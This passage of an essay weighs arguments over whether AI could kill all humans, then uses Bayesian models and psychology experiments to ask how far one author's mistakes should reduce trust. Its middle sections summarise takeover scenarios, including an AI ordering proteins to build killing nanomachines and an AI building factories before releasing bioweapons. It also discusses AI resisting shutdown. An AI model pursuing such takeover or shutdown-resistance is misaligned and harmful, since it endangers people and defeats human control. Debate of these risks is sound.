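In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts more of the argument than his title suggests. He expects superintelligent machines eventually, but he doesn't think machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if machines had both the motive and the intelligence, he says, somebody would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone do it well. He found that part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak, and he thinks people who predict extinction know almost nothing about how wars work.

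Defenders often say that you can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat you. The comparison depends on war resembling chess, where the better player nearly always wins and both sides start with equal pieces. Marcus and Pinker deny this resemblance. Better reasons to expect deaths are that surviving humans could interfere, for instance by building a rival AI, and that a system with no concern for people might use up the land and energy they need.

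If people permanently lose control but do not all die, the power-seeking and gradual versions of the argument are unaffected, but the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is false. Swoboda and colleagues note that philosophers such as Toby Ord count an irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, but they propose using the term mainly for extinction because most of the debate is about that. Their definition makes Marcus's question central.

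Loss of control without extinction might not be permanent. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries have dominated weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent.

### Evolution, nanotechnology and paperclips

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky and others take this as a warning that training a system for one thing can give it a desire for something else. The comparison supports a premise that the classic version of the argument needs, that AI will end up with the wrong goals, but it is not itself a premise. Without the comparison, that premise would still have support from the keys-and-chests experiment and from the misbehaviour that companies have found in their own models.

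Critics reply that AI developers can inspect what they've made and train it again, which makes them more like dog breeders than like natural selection. If so, the comparison to natural selection supports the argument less than it seems to. The gradual version of the argument doesn't use this comparison.

The nanotechnology dispute is about a scenario Yudkowsky described. In it, a superintelligent AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, gets someone to mix the proteins, and eventually produces tiny self-copying machines, "diamondoid bacteria", that kill everyone at the same time. In 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the research on building diamond-like structures atom by atom, found a small field with little experimental success, and argued that such machines were a poor candidate for a near-term threat.

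Even if titotal is right, an AI could still use an engineered disease, as it does in "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the passage that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases its biological weapons. It needs the factories first because killing everyone would leave nobody to run the power stations. Nanotechnology would let it skip that stage. The claim that AI could kill everyone somehow therefore doesn't depend on the nanotechnology scenario, but the claim that people would get no warning does require some technology of that kind.

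The paperclip story was meant to show that a machine could be deadly without hating anyone. In it, somebody tells a superintelligent machine to make paperclips, and it turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker calls this preposterous, and as a forecast it is, but the point holds even if nobody ever builds a paperclip machine. The story does mislead about *how* a machine's goals would go wrong. It suggests that developers will type in a single crude goal, but they now train systems on vast amounts of human writing.

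### How much depends on speed?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that the classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, developers will see small versions of its problems and can fix them before they become deadly. Without the jump, the idea that humanity gets only one try is much harder to defend.

The usual reasons for expecting a jump are that AI will improve AI, and that fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had an enormous effect on what each species can do. Grace accepts that this feedback happens but says it can happen at any speed, since technology has been helping to improve technology for centuries. The important difference between the brains may have been in communication, which AI systems already have. Her outline of the basic case allows for either a rapid takeover or a slow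 accumulation of resources.

A fast takeoff would be a problem for the gradual version, because people need time to hand over their decisions and a machine that seized power in a week would leave them none. Evidence of a slow takeoff therefore counts against Bostrom's version and slightly in favour of Kulveit's.

### What a date can do

The headline "AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030" could be true even if AI kills all humans in 2045. Marcus has different reasons for doubting each date. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall quotes him disagreeing with Coxon about timing but still calling the account a "disconcerting (and plausible)" picture of how people think inside two leading laboratories.

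"AI 2027" is easy to misread in the same way. Pinker reports that 2027 was the *modal* forecast, the single most likely year for arrival, and that the *median* forecasts, the dates by which arrival had even odds, were somewhat later. The killing in the story happens in mid-2030. A reader who takes the title as the date of the apocalypse will think the argument has failed once 2027 passes without one.

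A date such as the leaflet's "by 2029" matters most for deciding what to do. If dangerous systems are two years away, a government has to use its existing laws and experts. If they're thirty years away, it can fund research and train more people.

The danger depends partly on when AGI arrives, because more time gives people more chance to learn. In the discussion of a sceptical post, one participant put the chance of doom below 1 percent if AGI arrives after 2040, assuming that people would have worked out how to control it by then. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30 percent if AGI arrives within five years and 10 percent if it arrives later. Someone who gives the early date a 60 percent chance faces a total risk of 22 percent. If new evidence cuts that chance to 20 percent, the total falls to 14 percent. A missed deadline can therefore lower the estimated risk, but it is far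 from refuting the argument that AI is dangerous.

### What people actually disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagree. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and used language models to extract what each guest concluded about AI and why. The models also sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers.

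On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs in which the same person held both, which left 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these, or 82 percent, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then identified the points of conflict and which of them were *roots*, meaning disagreements that would remain if the two sides settled the others.

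| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Factual claims made up much of what the guests said, but much less of what they disagreed about. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree, again, about the premises on speed and correction, namely whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

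If the pattern holds more widely, correcting a false anecdote will rarely settle an argument about AI risk, because the anecdote wasn't what divided the two sides. But the study can't show how much any one premise supports its conclusion, and podcast guests aren't a random sample of any population. Koçak and colleagues had two people check 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but it is weaker evidence for the later judgement of which disagreements were roots.

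Three-quarters of the conclusions in the podcast depended on at least one unstated premise. About a third of causal claims were unstated, compared with under a tenth of factual ones. So the premises people disagree about most are among those they are most likely to leave out.

### Is the core itself the weak part?

Many sceptics would say that the central arguments are weak too. Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, divides the case into long lists of doubtful claims, which he ignores, and short arguments of the form "powerful things are unpredictable", which he thinks prove little. He rejects the comparison with evolution and the assumption of a fast takeoff without much discussion. He then allows the short arguments one bit of evidence in total, which he says would raise a 13 percent chance of doom to 30 percent. One bit would double the odds to 0.30, which is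 a probability of 23 percent. He seems to have read the odds as a probability, a peripheral error that doesn't weaken his objection.

One reply to Zoellner was that long arguments aren't always fragile, because many details only explain what the speaker means and needn't be true for the conclusion to hold. Another participant agreed but thought this didn't help the argument. He said that even with every unnecessary detail removed and everything the speaker left unsaid added, it would still need several premises that nobody has established. He found the premise about motivation weakest, and asked why a superintelligent system would want to harm anyone.

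Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they can't find a standard argument to answer. They have a point, since a defender who loses an exchange about intelligence explosions can switch to gradual disempowerment without conceding the loss. It is reasonable to have several arguments, but a defender who switches between them should say so, and should lower their overall estimate of the risk if the first one fails. Critics should likewise say which argument they are answering, because refuting Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't refute Carlsmith.

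After listing more than a dozen gaps, Grace still thought enough of them might be resolved in the dangerous direction to make AI a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone became confident that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. Her position is hard to refute from either side. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, begins with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't, and could trust the answer because they understood the reactions fairly well. Nobody yet understands how training gives an AI system its goals well enough to do a similar calculation.

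## When one mistake is a good reason to doubt the rest

A reader who can't judge for herself how training shapes an AI system's goals has to rely on people who say they can. She can't check their main conclusion, but she can check some of their smaller claims. Each mistake she finds is evidence about their *source reliability*, which is how often a speaker's checkable claims turn out to be true. Probability theory gives a fairly clear answer to how much a mistake should make her doubt their other claims, and that answer depends heavily on how many claims she checked. People who report mistakes often leave that number out.

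### A source who may be guessing

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of the problem in 2003. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, an unreliable one answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which kind she is hearing. Real speakers don't answer at random, but Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend the assumption as a way to represent how little a listener knows about where an unreliable speaker's claims come from.

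Let h be the probability she gives the claim before the source asserts it, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source would assert it anyway. After she hears it:

New probability of the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

New probability that the source is reliable = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose a stranger tells a listener something she considers only 10 percent likely. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he is reliable, and that an unreliable speaker would say it half the time, whether or not it was true. After hearing him, she should think the claim is about 31 percent likely and the chance that he is reliable is about 23 percent. Someone who hears for the first time that AI could take control of the future from humans might reasonably find the claim more likely and trust the speaker less.

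If she already knows that the claim is false, h is 0 and her trust in him also drops to 0. Reliable sources never make mistakes in this model, so a single mistake proves that he is guessing and that his other claims are worthless as evidence. That is much too strict for real authors, but the general point still holds. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) observes that a claim that turns out to be false should affect our view of the speaker, whether it was a lie or an honest error.

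Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) argued in *Argument Content and Argument Source* for another consequence, that the strength of the evidence and the reliability of the speaker multiply. (Students in their experiments judged arguments in roughly this way.) A speaker whom the listener only partly trusts can therefore raise her confidence only up to a limit, and an author whom readers half trust gains very little by finding a more dramatic story. If the listener starts out 50 percent confident in the claim and 60 percent confident that the speaker is reliable, her confidence in the claim can rise to at most 80 percent under Bovens and Hartmann's formula, even if he reports evidence that would settle the matter if it were real.

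### Five checked claims

In a more realistic version, careful authors also make mistakes. Suppose they get 5 percent of their checkable claims wrong, and careless authors get 30 percent wrong. A reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a particular author is careful. She checks five of his claims and finds one error.

A careful author would make exactly one error in five with probability 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.204. For a careless author the figure is 5 × 0.30 × 0.70⁴, or about 0.360. Bayes' rule combines these with her starting view:

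P(careful) = (0.8 × 0.204) / (0.8 × 0.204 + 0.2 × 0.360) ≈ 0.69

To find the chance that one of his unchecked claims is true, she averages over the two kinds of author: 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.70 ≈ 0.87. The last column below gives the chance that six unchecked claims are all true, calculated the same way.

| Errors found in five claims | Author is careful | One unchecked claim is true | Six unchecked claims are all true |
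|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| One | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

One error in five claims hardly affects how far a reader can trust any other single claim. Two errors in five matter a good deal, especially for a chain of claims, which goes from probably true to probably false. The core argument is a chain, so a reader who has accepted every link on one author's word should worry more about that author's mistakes than a reader who wanted a single fact.

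The calculation assumes that errors are independent once we know whether the author is careful or careless. One mistake makes another more likely only because it suggests that the author is careless. The chain starts at 0.61 rather than 0.90⁶, which is 0.53, because of this shared cause. A careful author will probably get all six claims right, and a careless one almost certainly won't. If three of the claims came from the same bad newspaper article, an error in one would make errors in the other two much more likely than the calculation implies. The calculation also assumes that the checked claims are a fair sample. Claims about a warehouse are easier to get right than claims about future machines, so even a careful author may do worse on the claims she can't check.

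An error can lower or raise the reader's trust in an author, depending on how many claims she checked. If she checks a single claim and it is wrong, the chance that the author is careful falls to 0.40. If she checks twenty and finds one error, the chance rises to above 0.99, because a careless author would have made about six. When a critic points out a mistake, she can't tell how much it should affect her trust unless he also says how many claims he checked.

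Even in the worst row of the table, the opposites of the author's claims aren't likely. They would be likely only if the reader thought the author tends to say the opposite of the truth, as buyers may think of the used-car dealer in Collins and colleagues' example.

A reader's disagreement with an author is a poor substitute for checking the author's claims. Merdes and colleagues distinguish between judging a source by whether its reports turn out to be right, as one can with a pregnancy test, and judging it by how well its reports fit what the listener already believes. They simulated listeners who received ten reports from one source and adjusted their trust by the second method. Those who began with no useful knowledge of the subject ended up hardly more accurate than listeners who never adjusted their trust. A sceptic who counts "AI systems will seek power" as one of an author's mistakes,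 and then distrusts the author's case for that claim because of the mistake, is counting his own opinion twice.

### When the reader can check the argument herself

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky argues that a speaker's standing matters much less once you have examined the speaker's reasons. In his example, a sprinkler runs for 10 percent of the night, and the pavement is slippery for 90 percent of the time it is running. If you know only that it's night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9 percent. Once you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it's also night doesn't change it, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

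He thinks truth, arguments and experts have a similar relationship. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts who see those arguments come to believe the claims. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists. Someone who has the whole argument in front of her no longer needs the sign:

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

By the same reasoning, an author's unrelated mistakes don't make an argument wrong. A valid proof is still valid if the mathematician gets a date wrong in the preface.

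Yudkowsky adds conditions that limit how often this helps in the AI debate. The reader has to understand the argument, or she is still relying on the person who made it. A good authority is also more likely to know of opposing evidence, which she can't discover by studying the evidence he chose to present. And some steps in an argument depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire. Yudkowsky would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, although he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

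Most readers of the core argument are somewhere in between. They can follow the reasoning about shutdown, but very few can judge whether developers will learn to set a system's goals reliably. An author's carelessness should barely affect their trust in the shutdown reasoning, but it gives them a good reason to want another source for the claim about developers.

### Whose mistake was it?

Authors pass on a lot of information they didn't produce. Merdes and colleagues describe a doctor who may tell a patient either that he has a disease or that his blood test shows a raised marker for it. In the second case she is relaying a laboratory's result. If the laboratory mixed up the samples, the patient should doubt his other results from that laboratory, but he has learned little about how reliable the doctor's own diagnoses are.

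The leaflet mixes sources in the same way. Whoever invented the Rotterdam story had nothing to do with the expert surveys, so once a reader has looked up the survey figure, the story is no further reason to doubt it.

Some mistakes should reduce trust more than the table suggests, such as a series of errors that all lean the same way. If an author's errors were equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger, five in a row would all exaggerate it about 3 percent of the time. A reader who finds such a run should trust the author a bit less, and should also assume that his unchecked figures are probably too alarming and adjust them downwards.

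The speaker's confidence in the mistaken claim also matters. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "95 percent" is wrong one time in twenty. Suppose an overconfident forecaster who says the same is wrong eight times in twenty. A single miss at "95 percent" then multiplies by eight the odds that the forecaster is overconfident. A miss at "60 percent" is much weaker evidence, since a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong 40 percent of the time at that level.

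An error is most damaging when it comes from the same method as the central claim. If the leaflet's author believed the cold-store story because it matched his idea of how machines behave, and believes that AI systems will resist shutdown for the same reason, then the frozen door handle is evidence against his judgement about shutdown. It isn't evidence against that judgement if he got the premise about shutdown from Carlsmith's report and the story from a friend in the pub.

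### When weak evidence suggests there is nothing better

An author can lose a reader's confidence without making a mistake. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) consider a reference for James, who wants to study mathematics. His maths teacher writes that he is punctual and polite. Those are good qualities, but the reader thinks less of James because the teacher would surely have praised his maths if there were anything good to say about it.

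The inference is sound when the writer would be more likely to stay silent if the claim were false than if it were true. It doesn't work if the writer is a tutor who sees James once a term and may know nothing about his maths, or if the reference has already praised his maths, since the remark about punctuality then doesn't suggest he is bad at it. Harris and colleagues found both exceptions when they tried such references on students.

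Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that good experimental evidence exists that AI systems resist shutdown. She also thinks a specialist would mention such evidence 80 percent of the time if it existed, and would never make it up. If a specialist writes a whole book chapter on the subject and offers only a story about a warehouse, her probability should fall to about 17 percent. The same omission in a volunteer's leaflet should lower it much less, because the volunteer may not know the research and has room for only a few lines.

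This gives authors a reason to be careful with decorative claims even when they are true. After a mistake, an expert who replaces the false story with a documented case fills the gap in the evidence, but one who only withdraws it gives the reader a second reason for doubt besides the error.

### From the witness box to the spot check

Courts once used the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), which treats witnesses as Bovens and Hartmann's model treats sources. In *The Santissima Trinidad*, an 1822 case about captured cargo, Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court wrote that courts were bound to apply it. He was writing about witnesses who spoke falsely on matters they could hardly have got wrong by accident, so even in this strongest form the maxim was about lying.

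The legal maxim "falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus" (false in one thing, false in everything) has lost most of its force. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence in the early twentieth century, called it worthless because people who lie about one thing often tell the truth about another, and jurors don't need a maxim to give them permission to disbelieve a liar. India's Supreme Court held in 1957 that it was only a rule of caution. Under California's standard instruction, criminal juries should consider disbelieving everything said by a witness who deliberately lied about something significant, but they may also accept the parts they think are true. Immigration law in the United States has gone the other way. Since 2005, it has let judges doubt an asylum seeker's whole account because of peripheral errors, meaning inaccuracies that don't go to the heart of the claim.

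Readers can test a non-fiction book by checking a sample of its claims, even though they can't cross-examine its author. The blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand invented a method for this, which is described in *Epistemic Spot Check* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The reader checks a few claims from the book's opening pages. If many are wrong, the reader expects the rest of the book to be similar, which is the same reasoning as in the five-claim calculation but without the arithmetic.

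In *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), Van Nostrand acknowledges the weaknesses of spot-checking. One book said that nobody built ships bigger than the Romans' until the fifteenth century. A quick search appeared to confirm this, which fooled her and three other people. She caught the error only because she happened to know how advanced medieval China was and thought to look up Chinese ships. Those had passed the Roman size about a century before European ships did. Thorough checking is possible but slow, and she spent between 10 and 20 hours on a single paragraph of a published paper.

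She also checked two books about the fall of the western Roman Empire, Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*. Both did almost perfectly, yet they explain the fall very differently. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and 6 times in Ward-Perkins's. Ward-Perkins brings it up mainly to dismiss it. Each author got his facts right but left out most of the other's. So a spot check can reveal a careless author, but passing one doesn't show that the author's explanation is right.

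In *How's That Epistemic Spot Check Project Coming*, Van Nostrand says that epistemic spot checks work badly on books that are severely flawed but deeply insightful. She had started looking for the facts an author's explanation depends on and checking those first, which is a better use of the time.

### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky is an obvious person to check, since few people did more to start the debate about AI risk and some readers take his probabilities on trust. In August 2023 a former admirer who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. He wrote that he knew nothing about quantum physics and found Yudkowsky persuasive about it, but that on nearly every subject he did know, he found Yudkowsky confident and badly mistaken. He generalised from those subjects to the rest and concluded that people should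 stop deferring to Yudkowsky.

The essay's main examples against Yudkowsky were about consciousness, whether animals have it, and how a rational agent should make decisions. Philosophers still argue about all three. One commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was far too confident on every topic but thought the essay also got some of the philosophy slightly wrong. Another thought Yudkowsky's decision theory was closer to the truth than its main rivals. A third wanted examples of clearer errors, such as a wrong figure for China's population.

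The third commenter had a point, because the essay mostly judges Yudkowsky by how well he agrees with its author. That method did little to help Merdes and colleagues' simulated listeners. The charge of overconfidence holds up better, because someone can be too sure of a view even if it turns out to be right. Readers can also check some of Yudkowsky's claims for themselves. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he said that Japan's real economic output had been trending downward until its central bank adopted the policies he favoured. Official figures show that output grew in both 2010 and 2012, before the bank changed its policies.

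Garfinkel (2022) made a narrower and better case the year before in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time, and he gave six examples to support his argument.

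Two of them are predictions that clearly failed. Up to 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 at the latest and, by default, to cause human extinction. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Three more examples depend on Garfinkel's judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and writing an AI that could improve itself without much computing power. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky treated the arguments of the early 2010s as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and that he relied too heavily on the idea that capable agents must have consistent preferences. The sixth example is that, as far as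 Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Errors like these ought to reduce trust in Yudkowsky's other claims, because they lean towards sudden and dramatic change and he was confident about them. His nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles his current one, since both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Some commenters compared the earlier forecast to a silly school essay that anybody might have written. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, and then found an organisation and devote years of work to preventing it.

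However, the list doesn't show how many claims Yudkowsky made in total. Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and gave himself about a 50 percent chance of wanting to correct something. Suppose Yudkowsky had made 120 checkable claims. By the standard used above, a careful author would have got about six wrong and a careless one about 36, so a list of six errors would be consistent with a careful author. In later comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel said he had first meant to present the examples as the beliefs that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. That would have been far more damaging, because nobody has many such beliefs and most of Yudkowsky's would have turned out to be wrong. Garfinkel dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it. He also conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about deference, and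 said he might remove the example about consistent preferences.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who does original work, and that people with spotless records have mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and still give his worldview considerable weight. In Ngo's illustration, Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the ideas behind a project and Ngo is 10 percent sure. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45 percent and giving it 30 percent of the weight produces 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20 percent. That is about twice Ngo's own figure, and he thought a factor of two rarely decides whether a project deserves funding.

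Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the probabilities matter far more than this for people who have to make decisions now. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99 percent, work to prevent engineered pandemics from ending humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, the same work keeps more than half its value. Shah had heard the 99.99 percent figure second-hand and accepted that it might not be Yudkowsky's real view, but a funder who took it literally would abandon nearly everything except AI.

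Garfinkel and Shah have the better case on the probabilities. Nobody in the exchange thought that readers should adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty unchanged, and being the first to see a danger doesn't make someone good at estimating its size. Garfinkel pointed out that a pioneer may have arrived early partly by being too confident. Ngo gives a good reason to keep reading Yudkowsky for ideas, but a reader who can follow an idea doesn't need its author's record to judge it. Garfinkel also recommended reading the arguments. He put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he described as "still extremely high".

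## How readers react to weak arguments and discovered mistakes

The figures for careful and careless authors show how much a mistake *should* reduce a reader's trust. Experiments measuring the actual effect have had mixed results. People sometimes turn against a whole case because of one weak argument or trivial mistake, and sometimes barely change their views when a false claim is corrected. The Rotterdam story could hurt the leaflet in two ways. A reader might believe the story but find it silly, and think less of the argument above it. Or she might find it impressive and later learn that it's false.

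### Weak support beside strong support

In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) tested whether extra arguments are harmless because readers can ignore any they find weak. In four experiments with German-language materials, some participants read one strong argument for a proposal, while others read the same argument with three or four weaker ones. All participants then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

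In the first experiment, a local politician wanted to renovate a cultural centre. His strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut energy use and air pollution. His weak ones were a brighter hall, friendlier lighting in the foyer and new terrace tiles. People who read all four arguments rated the renovation higher than people who read only the strong one.

The second experiment, about rebuilding a railway line, had the opposite result. The strong argument was that passengers would save 30 minutes. Adding that the ride would be less curvy, quieter and less shaky made people *less* favourable to the project.

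Obermaier and Koch suspected that the arguments about the cultural centre hadn't been weak enough. Participants had rated each of them slightly above the middle of a five-point scale of strength, while the railway arguments averaged slightly below it. Because they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, they tested it in two more experiments, using arguments that students had rated beforehand. One experiment was about a public swimming pool, and its weak arguments included removing scratches from the tiles. The other was about an annual health check for young adults. Its strong argument was early detection of heart disease, its moderately strong ones included dietary advice, and its weak ones included a free video about cholesterol and a chance to get out of one's daily routine.

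| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderately strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.88 | not tested | 4.22 |
| Railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

The harm from weak arguments is fairly small, at 0.39 standard deviations for the swimming pool topic, which had 118 participants. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and are easier to pass. On a two-tailed test, the swimming pool result still passes the usual 5 percent threshold, at about 4 percent, but the railway result misses it, at about 8 percent. The best reason to believe in the effect is that it appeared for three topics.

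### Adding and averaging

Even a poor argument helps a case a little if readers *add* up the credit they give each argument, but it lowers their rating of the case if they *average* the arguments' quality. The railway scores look like averaging. The three weak arguments alone scored 2.70, the strong one alone scored 3.75, and all four together scored 3.47. Readers would produce that combined score by giving the strong argument about three-quarters of the weight. If they had weighted all four equally, the score would have been about 2.96.

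The cultural centre is harder to explain this way because the combined score was higher than either part, but an average can produce that result if it includes the reader's starting opinion. Suppose she starts at 2 and reads an argument worth 5, which takes her to 3.5. Three more arguments worth 4 each would raise her average to 3.8, and three worth 2 each would lower it to 2.6. On this account, each argument pulls the reader's opinion toward the argument's own value, so an argument worth less than her current opinion lowers it. Obermaier and Koch didn't test how their readers combined the arguments, so this is only a possible explanation.

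The *dilution effect* is the finding that adding weak or irrelevant support to strong support can lower belief in the conclusion. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe an early demonstration by Shanteau. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. One box held 70 percent white beads and 30 percent red, and the other held the reverse. The first two beads were white, which makes the mostly white box more likely:

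0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845

The next two beads were one white and one red. Both boxes are equally likely to give that pair, so the probability should have stayed at 84.5 percent, both then and after another white and another red. Participants' average estimates were 69.3 percent after two beads, 64.0 after four and 60.6 after six. They were too cautious at first and became more cautious after seeing evidence that favored neither box.

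The same thing happens with evidence that does point the right way. Hotaling and colleagues give the example of a bank robbery. One witness is confident that she saw John Smith do it. A second saw only that the robber was a man of Smith's height and race. The second witness's account rules out many other people, so it should make people more confident that Smith is guilty, but it usually makes them less confident.

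In an experiment by Hotaling and colleagues, 19 students decided which of two men a face resembled. Weak evidence in one half of the face diluted strong evidence in the other half more when the halves were shifted apart, which meant students had to combine them deliberately. Readers of a leaflet also have to combine its claims deliberately.

A weak reason can make a conclusion seem less likely even when it is the only reason given. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, called this the *weak evidence effect*. People who received one weak reason to expect a public policy to succeed thought success less likely than people who received no reason, although participants who judged the reason separately agreed that it was supportive. In another experiment, weak evidence made people less willing to bet on the outcome of the 2010 US midterm elections.

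Perhaps people assumed there was no better reason to give, as readers of James's reference did. Fernbach and colleagues ran an experiment to rule this out and still found the effect. They think people concentrate on the cause they are given and forget that the outcome could have other causes. If so, someone who asks how AI could kill everyone, and hears only about diamondoid bacteria, might come away thinking extinction less likely than before she asked.

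### When more arguments do persuade

Moderately strong arguments helped in Obermaier and Koch's experiments, and weak ones sometimes help too. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, varied how much an issue affected the students who read about it. When it hardly affected them, three strong and three weak arguments together persuaded them more than the three strong ones alone. When it affected them directly, the weak arguments added nothing. Petty and Cacioppo think this is because people who don't care much about an issue use the number of arguments as a shortcut.

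That fits badly with the later experiments. Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose proposals that mattered little to their readers, and weak arguments still did harm. They suggest that people who care about an issue might judge weak arguments for it less harshly, because they would see more in them. Perhaps Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments were better than a free video about cholesterol. Whatever the reason, an audience's level of interest isn't enough to predict what an extra argument will do.

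The order of the arguments might matter too. Obermaier and Koch always put the weak arguments first and the strong one last, but the leaflet begins with its best paragraph and follows it with the date, the story and the survey.

Authors are also poor judges of which of their arguments are weak. The engineer at the station finds the cold store story about a door silly, but it may be the only part of the leaflet that the commuter finds plausible. Obermaier and Koch similarly note that a teenager looking for a partner may care more about the bad breath smoking causes than about lung cancer. They identified weak arguments by asking people like their readers, and a campaigner could do the same in an afternoon.

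### A confident witness gets something wrong

Trials are convenient for psychologists studying discovered mistakes, because jurors have to judge a stranger on a matter they can't check. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with witnesses who made errors.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two studies. In the first, 48 students read a transcript about a theft on a campus, in which the key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also said that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half before the victim said he had. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony didn't contain this error, but less credible when it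 did. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an uncertain witness made the error as when a confident witness made none.

Only about a dozen students read each of the four versions of the transcript, so the second experiment is more persuasive. In it, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident, and at first they preferred the confident one. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. These errors had nothing to do with the accident, but people now found the uncertain witness more credible. Tenney and colleagues advised people to show only as much confidence as they can justify, or else "the thirteenth stroke of the clock will cast the other twelve in doubt".

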